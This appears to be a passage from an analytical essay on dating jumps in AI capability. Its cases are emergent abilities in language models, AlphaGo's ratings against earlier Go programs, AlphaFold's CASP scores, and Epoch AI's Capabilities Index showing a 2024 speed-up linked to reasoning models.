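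Even these bends are partly predictable. When Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, the ability appeared at a higher loss, and the size of the shift depended on the amount of extra training. By extrapolating back to almost no extra training, they could sometimes predict whether models trained with four times as much compute would have the ability. If the compute of the largest models grows about tenfold a year, the rate implied by the debate under Sempere's survey, such a prediction would give about seven months' notice.

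Researchers who train only one model of each size may see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from 200 random starting points at each size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer sums and models that had not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

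Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters in 80 random ways and trained each version further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. The results still split into two clusters when measured by loss instead of exact match. This matters for an episode list because developers rarely train their largest model more than once, so part of a jump may be the luck of one training run.

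In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that p rises smoothly. They followed small language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starting points for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then leapt between one saved version of the model and the next. The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a network draws on. Copying the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap recovered most of the gain. Larger models leapt earlier on average.

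These were small models, and most of the analysis used a single prompt for each task. The result still shows that the 2023 explanation can fail at its first step. If p itself jumps, no smooth metric will remove the jump. But this jump happens during training, and people outside the company usually see only the finished model, so it may not show up as a jump between releases.

Other recent work is split. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switch abruptly between ways of behaving during training, even when scored by probabilities, though the models' results on ten common datasets stayed stable. By contrast, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026)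 cites evidence that smooth metrics make results on five benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable at 0.01 percent of the final compute. That evidence comes from choosing between sets of training data, which is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

The October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. On the evidence so far, the metric explanation is strong for GPT-3's arithmetic and much weaker for MMLU.

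### Whether partial credit matters

Even where a harsh metric explains the jump, many people care about that metric. Wei points out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Snell and colleagues add that in many settings that matter for policy, the relevant metric may itself be discontinuous. A program that is 95 percent correct, including malicious software, may not run. If a warning is meant to prepare people for what a system can do, they need the date when the system starts getting whole answers right.

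Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures height can anticipate success. The post argues that real tasks are often harder to forecast, because a long piece of reasoning requires many steps to go right and nobody may know the steps until a model has solved the task. In the p^L formula, L is then unknown and p differs between steps.

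Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That follows only if forecasters have picked the right smooth metric beforehand and know how it translates into finished work. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer's 2023 paper does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

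Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed with Wei less than the word "mirage" suggests. They accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, and recommended smooth metrics mainly for forecasting. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

It makes sense for an episode list to record the date from the harsh metric and also calculate the size of the jump on a smooth one. An episode that appears only on the harsh metric belongs with the threshold crossings, while one that appears on both is a better candidate for a capability jump. METR's time horizon involves the same choice, because it depends on the success rate a model must reach.

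### From model size to a date

These studies mostly plot scores against model size, compute or loss, but a retrospective test needs scores plotted against dates. In GPT-3, for example, four-digit addition took about 13 times as much training compute as three-digit addition, but both results come from the same 2020 paper and so have the same date.

The table takes six entries from Wei and colleagues' list and adds the year of the paper they cite for each.

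| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared | Year of the cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2020 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2020 |
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 2021 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2021 |
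| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2022 |
| Reasoning step by step without worked examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2022 |

A model's size is a poor guide to when an ability appeared. Eight-digit addition came after four-digit addition, but in a model with less than a thousandth as many parameters, because researchers had found a better way to train models to add. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, had not. Wei and colleagues themselves say that the size at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

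The last row shows that knowing when a model was released may not be enough to date one of its abilities. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but the paper on step-by-step reasoning without examples came out two years later, so an indicator that moved in 2021 would have moved after the model's release but before the paper.

To date a jump on such a curve, an analyst needs the best score at each earlier date on the same test, with enough questions to distinguish a small score from zero. The analyst also has to decide whether to count scores obtained with special prompts or extra training. If every earlier score is zero or at chance, the jump has no finite size in years, like the steps from zero to one that AI Impacts excludes. Only a smoother metric can give it a finite size.

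Conversely, a score that rises smoothly with compute can still jump when plotted against time. Suppose a score gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the largest models use ten times as much compute each year. If one developer then trains a model with 1,000 times the compute of the previous year's largest model, the score rises by 15 points. That is three years of progress in one year, which puts the model two years ahead of the trend. The scores would still form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

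The argument over GPT-3's curves isn't enough to determine whether GPT-3 belongs on an episode list. That would require giving the best language models of 2018 and 2019 the same arithmetic problems as GPT-3 and scoring their answers both by exact match and by the number of wrong digits.

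## AlphaGo and AlphaFold: which earlier trend to compare with

Almost nobody had given GPT-3's predecessors the tests used on GPT-3, but researchers in computer Go and protein structure prediction had published scores for years before Google's AI company DeepMind entered those fields with AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Few people dispute DeepMind's scores, but people disagree about what someone should have predicted from the earlier ones.

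### The ratings in the AlphaGo paper

Go is hard for computers because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves by simulating many games to the end. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that suggest moves and estimate who is winning.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, ran a tournament between AlphaGo and earlier programs and rated them all on an Elo scale. A 230-point lead means a 79 percent chance of winning and equals roughly one dan, the rank used for strong amateurs. They also ran AlphaGo with different numbers of CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs (the chips that run neural networks).

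| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1298 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 |
| AlphaGo, two GPUs | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2738 |
| AlphaGo, full single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |

The full single-machine version was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or just over four dan, and won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. The distributed version beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional rated 2908, by five games to none. Fan Hui won two of their five faster, informal games.

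### How much of the gap was hardware

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016 that AlphaGo's lead looked smaller given DeepMind's resources, which included a team of 15 to 20 people, a large set of human games and far more computing power than any earlier Go project had reported. He proposed tracking several frontiers, such as one for small teams with modest hardware and another for large teams with huge clusters. Comparing Crazy Stone with distributed AlphaGo mixes these two frontiers.

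The ratings partly support this argument. On the smallest hardware, one GPU, AlphaGo was only 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about one dan. The distributed version was 1,211 points ahead, so running on one GPU removes about four-fifths of the lead.

But the one-GPU result is an unreliable basis for comparison. A second GPU added 557 points, while going from four GPUs to eight added only 40. Having 40 parallel searches queue for a single chip probably held back the one-GPU version. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or three and a half dan.

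Silver and colleagues also ran each rival on the best hardware configuration it supported. With both neural networks switched off, AlphaGo's search had a rating of only 1457 on the same machine, below Crazy Stone and Zen. The extra hardware helped because the networks could make use of it. Brundage thought there was probably some algorithmic gain on equal hardware, but he wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster of comparable size, which would be a better test than any in the AlphaGo paper.

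Others drew a stronger conclusion from the result. According to Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thought progress in Go had confirmed his side of his debate with Hanson about "foom", a sudden and explosive improvement in AI. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) called AlphaGo a more significant advance in AI methods than Deep Blue, but noted that Deep Blue had beaten the best human player, which AlphaGo had not yet done.

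A comment under Hanson's post describes how the winning program in Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, gained about 400 Elo points in a year. The gain came from many separate changes, the largest worth about 80 points each. A program can therefore gain several hundred points in a year without a single big insight, although AlphaGo's lead was more than twice the Arimaa program's gain.

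For an episode list, the rating of the system as it played seems right, because Fan Hui lost to the cluster. The hardware adjustment is more useful for choosing indicators. If chips and staff produced much of the gain, an indicator based on spending on Go projects might have given a warning that one based on published algorithms did not.

### How fast Go programs had been improving

To express AlphaGo's lead in years, an analyst needs the yearly rate of improvement before it. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 on KGS, a server where people and programs play each other. The best programs in the AlphaGo paper had reached 6 dan. A gain of one dan in four years is about 57.5 points a year.

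Brundage pointed to a much more optimistic extrapolation from 2011, when Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years. A 5-dan program would be rated about 1,700 on the paper's scale, so it would have had to gain about 300 points a year to reach even Fan Hui's level in four years.

The table applies AI Impacts' formula to both rates, allowing one year since the previous record.

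| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Jump at 57.5 points a year | Jump at 300 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 252 | 3.4 years | −0.2 years |
| Two GPUs | 809 | 13.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Full single machine | 961 | 15.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Distributed | 1,211 | 20.1 years | 3.0 years |

Every version with at least two GPUs passes the ten-year threshold on the slow trend, but none comes close on the fast one. The choice of trend matters about as much as whether the system runs on one GPU or a cluster.

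Neither rate is very reliable. The slow rate is calculated from two ranks, both in whole dan, and Zen earned its rank in 2011 in games with 15 seconds per move. The fast rate is the minimum that Yamashita's forecast required, and by 2015 the programs had fallen well behind it. Brundage acknowledged that progress on KGS had slowed in the years before AlphaGo.

Games against professionals offer a third record. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. The program MogoTW won with seven stones around 2010, Zen beat a top-ranked professional with four in 2012, and Crazy Stone did the same in 2013. A straight line from seven stones in 2010 to four in 2013 reaches zero in 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, without a handicap in March 2016, about a year earlier than the line predicts. The handicap wins were single games against different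 opponents, so the line is only a rough guide.

Going further back doesn't help much. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* traces the first Go program to 1968, but cites the programmer David Fotland's warning that ratings from before programs played on KGS are poor. Programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no proper ratings.

Go programs were also improving faster just as AlphaGo appeared. Facebook's program darkforest reached 5 dan after gaining two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Both used neural networks. The tournament included neither, and Brundage thought that adding them would narrow the gap a little.

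### What experts had forecast

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. The gap between Crazy Stone and Fan Hui was 979 points, so closing it in a decade would take about 98 points a year. Measured against that rate, the full single-machine version of AlphaGo was 8.8 years ahead. Even the pessimistic experts' forecast implied faster progress than the recent KGS ranks suggested.

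Brundage objected that nobody had polled experts systematically. The pessimistic forecast came partly from Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone and knew the field well. But Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Game AI specialists had also agreed at a meeting that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

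Depending on the forecast, AlphaGo was most of a decade early (Coulom), within the expected period (Bowling) or slightly late (Yamashita). A list based on surprise would have to fix in advance whose forecasts count. Otherwise, the most pessimistic expert's forecast would determine which episodes qualify. Forecasts also depend on assumptions about effort. Someone who assumed that only a few hobbyists and academics would keep working on Go could reasonably have forecast ten years, but that assumption turned out to be wrong.

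### Three dates for AlphaGo

AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 5–9 October 2015. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, the day before *Nature* published the paper. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol four games to one on 9–15 March 2016. The October match is the best documented of these three events, but most people remember the March match.

The program also changed between the two matches. Andy Okun reported that David Silver said at a 2017 Go summit in China that the October version could give the best earlier programs a four-stone handicap, and that the March version could give the October version three stones. If a stone is worth about one dan, the second step, from October to March, was around 690 points in five months, on top of the 961 to 1,211 points of the first.

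The date chosen for AlphaGo also affects which programs belong to the earlier trend. The 7-dan version of Zen appeared between the October and March matches. If AlphaGo is dated to March, Zen raises the earlier frontier by one dan, and AlphaGo's own rating rises by about three dan. Combining the March date with the October ratings would therefore understate the jump.

### How CASP scores predictions

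Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a particular shape. Working out that shape in a laboratory is slow, so researchers have long tried to calculate it from the amino acid sequence. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested their methods every two years since 1994.

CASP is a blind test of protein structure prediction. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not published, or are about to find, and send out the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

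The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains the calculation. Software lays the predicted shape over the real one and checks how far each unit is from its true position:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of units within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and the others use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. Random predictions get about 20, and a score of about 50 means the overall shape is roughly right. Scores above 90 require the fine details to be right as well. Even a perfect method would rarely score 100, because the laboratory results contain errors.

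### The 2018 result

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and came first in the hardest category, proteins unlike any with a known structure. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who also competed that year, compared AlphaFold's gain with the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016, which he took as normal. He found that AlphaFold had gained about 1.8 times the average, and that the second-best group had gained almost exactly the average amount.

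In AI Impacts' terms, 1.8 contests' worth of progress equals 3.6 years. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of 1.6 years. AlQuraishi called this an anomalous leap but warned that his estimate of the normal rate came from only a few contests. The mix of proteins also changes from one contest to the next, so average scores aren't strictly comparable.

The choice of baseline years matters a great deal because progress before AlphaFold was uneven. By AlQuraishi's account, scores were almost flat for about ten years before 2012, rose a little in 2014 and then rose sharply in 2016. The 2016 gain was about as large as AlphaFold's, though it received little press coverage. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro, who judged the hardest category in 2018, described two huge transformations in a row. If the 2016 gain is taken as the normal rate, AlphaFold's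 2018 result is not a jump.

AlQuraishi also considered what would have happened without DeepMind. A group led by Jinbo Xu had independently thought of predicting distances between units, and another, led by Yang Zhang, had better software for turning predictions into shapes. He thought the field might have combined the two by 2020. That would put AlphaFold about two years ahead, close to the 1.6 years from the trend. Results from Kryshtafovych and colleagues give this estimate some support, since the automatic prediction servers of 2020, which did not include AlphaFold, performed about as well as the best groups of 2018.

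### The 2020 result with and without 2018

*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) reports that a new version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 across all targets in 2020. It made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, compared with a third of the targets in 2018. The organisers found that the targets were harder than in the previous few contests, so easier targets can't explain the gain.

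The median of 92.4 covers easy and hard proteins, so it can't be compared directly with the 2018 figures for hard ones, but a rough series for hard proteins is possible. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a personal blog post about AlQuraishi's analysis, says AlphaFold raised the score from about 40 to 58 points in 2018. If that 18-point gain equals 1.8 contests of normal progress, a normal contest adds 10 points, which puts the 2012 score at about 20. Since the 2016 gain was about as large as AlphaFold's, the 2014 score was about 22. For 2020, the trend line of Kryshtafovych and colleagues ends at about 85 for the most difficult proteins.

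The table compares the jumps in 2018 and 2020 with different stretches of the series 20, 22, 40, 58 and 85. The first row assumes a flat score of 20 from 2002 to 2012. The last column uses the logarithm of the distance from 100, much as AI Impacts used the logarithm of the error rate for AlexNet.

| Years used for the trend | Jump in 2018 | Jump in 2020 | Jump in 2020, log of distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
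| 2002–2016 | 10.6 years | 16.9 years | 48.1 years |
| 2012–2016 | 1.6 years | 3.4 years | 12.3 years |
| 2014–2016 | 0 years | 1.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 2012–2018 | not applicable | 2.3 years | 7.6 years |

With a trend that starts in 2012, including the 2018 result cuts the 2020 jump from 3.4 years to 2.3, just above a two-year threshold. These figures use a 2018 score of 58, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the 2018 trend line slightly above 60 for the hardest proteins. With a score of 60, the jump is 3.0 years if the trend excludes 2018 and 1.8 years if it includes 2018, which would take 2020 off the list. On the logarithmic scale, the jump passes the ten-year threshold only if the trend excludes 2018.

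There is a case for each choice. Including 2018 makes sense from the viewpoint of 2019, when a forecaster would have seen that score and updated the trend. But if the question is how far DeepMind moved the field, including 2018 makes its second advance look ordinary by counting its first as part of the trend. The two advances could also count as a single episode. The score rose by 45 points from 2016 to 2020, which is nine years of progress at the 2012–2016 rate. Since only four years had passed, the jump is five years.

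AI Impacts' rule of starting a new trend after two surprises in a row gives a different jump depending on where the record begins. If the record begins with the flat decade, 2016 and 2018 are both surprises, so 2020 is compared with a new trend of 9 points a year and the jump is one year. If it begins in 2012, only 2018 is a surprise, so 2020 is compared with the old trend of 5 points a year and the jump is 3.4 years.

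The 2020 result can also be compared with AlQuraishi's forecast. In 2018, he extended the new, faster trend and wrote that an average score of about 85 might be possible in two more contests, in 2022. Scores on the hard proteins reached roughly that level in 2020, two years early. He also recalled expecting that scores above 90 for most targets would have to wait until the late 2020s, which would make the 2020 result most of a decade early. But he had not written that forecast down at the time, and a list of episodes should give more weight to forecasts with a date on them.

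A 2020 jump appears under nearly all of these choices, though its size is disputed. The case for a 2018 jump is much weaker, because it depends on treating the 2016 gain as unusual.

### Dating a jump from a contest held every two years

CASP dates predictions quite precisely, because groups have only weeks to submit each one, but it doesn't show when capabilities changed between contests. The 2020 AlphaFold was an entirely different system from the 2018 one, and DeepMind could have built a version capable of the 2020 scores at any time between the two contests. CASP results alone therefore can't show whether an indicator that moved in the middle of 2019 came a year before the advance or some months after it.

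The 2020 result became public at the end of November, when the CASP conference opened, months after the groups had submitted their predictions. A single contest can also cover more than one system. AlQuraishi reports that halfway through the 2018 contest, DeepMind's team found that a much simpler way of turning its predictions into protein shapes was accurate enough, and switched to it.

The gap between contests can also decide whether an event counts as a jump. Suppose CASP had run an extra contest in 2019 and the best score on hard proteins had been 71.5, halfway between 58 and 85. At the 2012–2016 rate of 5 points a year, each step would be a jump of 1.7 years, and neither would meet a two-year threshold. With no contest in 2019, the same progress appears as one jump of 3.4 years, which does meet it.

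The shape of the change is just as hard to establish. Telling a level jump from a slope change requires at least two scores after the event, and the next contest was not until 2022, when the scale had little room left. The score for hard proteins was 85 in 2020, so even a return to the old rate of 5 points a year would have taken it to 95 by 2022, above the level of about 90 that the organisers had treated as the practical limit before AlphaFold.

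## The 2024 speed-up: a one-off jump or a faster trend

Language models yield far more scores than a contest held every two years, because several companies release models throughout the year and test each one on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, most of them from the research group Epoch AI, developed a way to combine those results into a single score for each model. Epoch AI now publishes such scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which shows progress speeding up in 2024. People disagree about whether this was a level jump, a slope change or both, and about when it began.

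### One scale for models and benchmarks

A model from 2022 and one from 2026 have rarely taken the same tests. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Nobody observes these numbers directly, so the method fits them to all the scores at once.

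Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

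A ten-point gain in capability adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, so the same model can seem to jump on ARC-AGI while improving slowly on WeirdML.

The formula can also be used to estimate C from a score. Suppose one model has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent, and another only on WeirdML and scored 39 percent. The formula gives a C of about 150 for the first and 140 for the second. The two models can be compared without a shared test because other models took both tests, and their scores were used to estimate the difficulties and slopes. In practice one score is not enough for a reliable estimate, and Epoch AI requires at least four between 10 and 90 percent.

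Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only for comparing models or rates of progress. It treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to a rise from 140 to 150. A model's score can shift a little when Epoch AI refits the index with new results, even if none of those results are for that model.

A single index score can't capture everything about a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall index scores predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A different mix of benchmarks would therefore change which models lead.

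### Error bars and the years before 2023

Ho and colleagues drew their first error bars by shifting one score until the overall error of the fit rose by 5 percent. These bars show how sensitive the fit is, but they don't give probabilities. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the switch to a method that does. The index now has a 90 percent credible interval, which contains the true value with 90 percent probability if the model's assumptions hold. The intervals measure position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no error bars because their scores are fixed by definition.

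Early models have much wider error bars than recent ones. The table uses the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 speed-up, which predates the switch.

| Model | Date | ECI | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
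| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The published index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have so few scores. The analysis of the speed-up had to include them, since otherwise it would have had barely a year of earlier progress for comparison.

The error bars on the early scores extend mostly downwards, so growth before 2024 may have been faster than estimated. A line from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus, the leading model of February 2024, rises by about 10 points a year. If Gopher's true score was at the bottom of its range, the line rises by 20 points a year, which is faster than any rate the analysis found after 2024. That is an extreme case, and Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change much without the early models, though it advises caution about any score from before 2023.

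### Fitting a single break

The analysis starts from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record, and those form the frontier. Epoch AI then fitted a line with one bend:

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

Here t is time and k is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before k, so the slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. The computer tries 5,000 values of k, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates. For each k, it finds the best a, b and c and adds up the squared distances between the line and the 17 scores. It then picks the date with the smallest total.

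The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85. The same method put the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40 percent. Ho and colleagues had also found a break in April 2024, using the original version of the scale. Their slope ratio was 1.95, slightly below the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration.

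A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, correct for this by adding a penalty for each extra number, and lower values are better. AIC was 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the bent one, and BIC was 50.4 and 47.0. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the original frontier scores, allowing repeats. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90 percent of them and the lower BIC in about 80 percent.

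That is decent evidence for some kind of speed-up, but the details are much less certain. When the group resampled the data and refitted the line, the middle 90 percent of the slope ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break dates ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The analysis also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve that steepens steadily, which would have no break date.

### The effect of release frequency

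A frontier trend depends on how often companies release models as well as on how good the models are. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

Suppose the models inside a company improve by exactly 10 points a year. The company releases its best model once a year for two years and then every three months. If an analyst carries each record forward until the next one, the public frontier averages 0, 10, 23.75 and 33.75 points in the first four years. The gain in the third year is 13.75 points, nearly 40 percent above the true rate, and the gain in the fourth year is 10 again. The third-year gain is larger only because more frequent releases kept the public frontier closer to the company's best model.

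That would be a false episode for someone who wants to know what AI companies can build, though the gain in what the public can use is real.

Release frequency also affects the fit because periods with more records carry more weight if each record counts as one data point. Eleven of Epoch AI's 17 records came after the break, and four of the six before it date from the winter and spring of 2021–22. The only records from the two years before the break are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

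### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) repeated the exercise more thoroughly, covering the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML.

For each metric, the study compared eight candidate trends. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once if the data justified it, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The other five candidates were curves that steepen over time, ranging from one that is almost straight to a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date.

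The researchers chose the data points in four ways, partly because of the problem with release frequency:

| Choice of data | What counts as a point |
|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beat all earlier ones |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily record | The best score available on each day |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line drawn from each record to the next, read off daily |

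The last option protects best against a change in the release schedule, because the frontier no longer stays flat until the next model is released.

The study chose among the eight curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting later scores, then added one more score and repeated the test. The researchers decided beforehand to judge the curves by predictions up to six months ahead. Prediction is a harder test than fitting past scores, because a curve with many adjustable parameters can follow old scores closely and still forecast badly.

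Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so the study found both a one-off jump and a faster trend. The main conclusions held for all four choices of data. But some of the steepening curves also predicted well on each metric, and the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

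The winning statistical model had an advantage because it used labels showing which AI models were reasoning models, whereas the date of the bend in the one-bend line had to be estimated from the data. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line, because no reasoning model had come out. So although the result is good evidence about what happened, it doesn't show what anyone could have predicted.

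WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted the scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not been training models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The series also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break might not show up.

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its two trend lines for the ECI. The frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6. The jump, measured as the 4.7-point gap between the lines, equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

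### Why the fitted break comes before the first reasoning model

The bend in the ECI falls five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the latest date in its 90 percent range, 19 August, is before their release, so reasoning models apparently did not start the speed-up.

Much of this puzzle comes from the formula. A bent line is continuous, so it can't include a level jump. If the scores do jump, the line can only reach the higher level by starting to climb sooner. This effect can be large. The reasoning line from September 2026, extended backwards, meets the other line from that month in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models.

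The table compares the results of refitting the 17 records from the original analysis without requiring the lines to meet. The last column is the sum of squared distances from the line, so a lower number means a closer fit.

| Model of the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Level jump | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | none | 237 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | none | 138 |
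| Separate lines from 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 points | 133 |

The bent line and the separate lines each use four fitted numbers and fit almost equally well. These 17 scores therefore can't show whether the trend bent in April or jumped in September.

One doubtful entry also supports the earlier date. The original data list one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7, so the old entry probably combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet holds the record from June at 130, and the best bend moves to mid-May. Its total error is then 141, compared with 128 for the separate lines.

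Reasoning models may not fully explain the speed-up, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. In the September 2026 data, the best non-reasoning score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4's error bar extends down to 120.8, so the earlier gain may have been nearer 7 points, but that would still be a slower rate.

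### Rival explanations

Epoch AI doesn't claim that written reasoning steps alone caused the change. Over the same few months, developers gave models more computing power for answering questions and used more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. A company could have expanded its reinforcement learning before it released anything labelled a reasoning model. That would explain why ordinary models improved faster from the spring of 2024, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm it.

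The speed-up may also not extend to all AI capabilities. The three metrics that show it rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields convenient for reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to grade.

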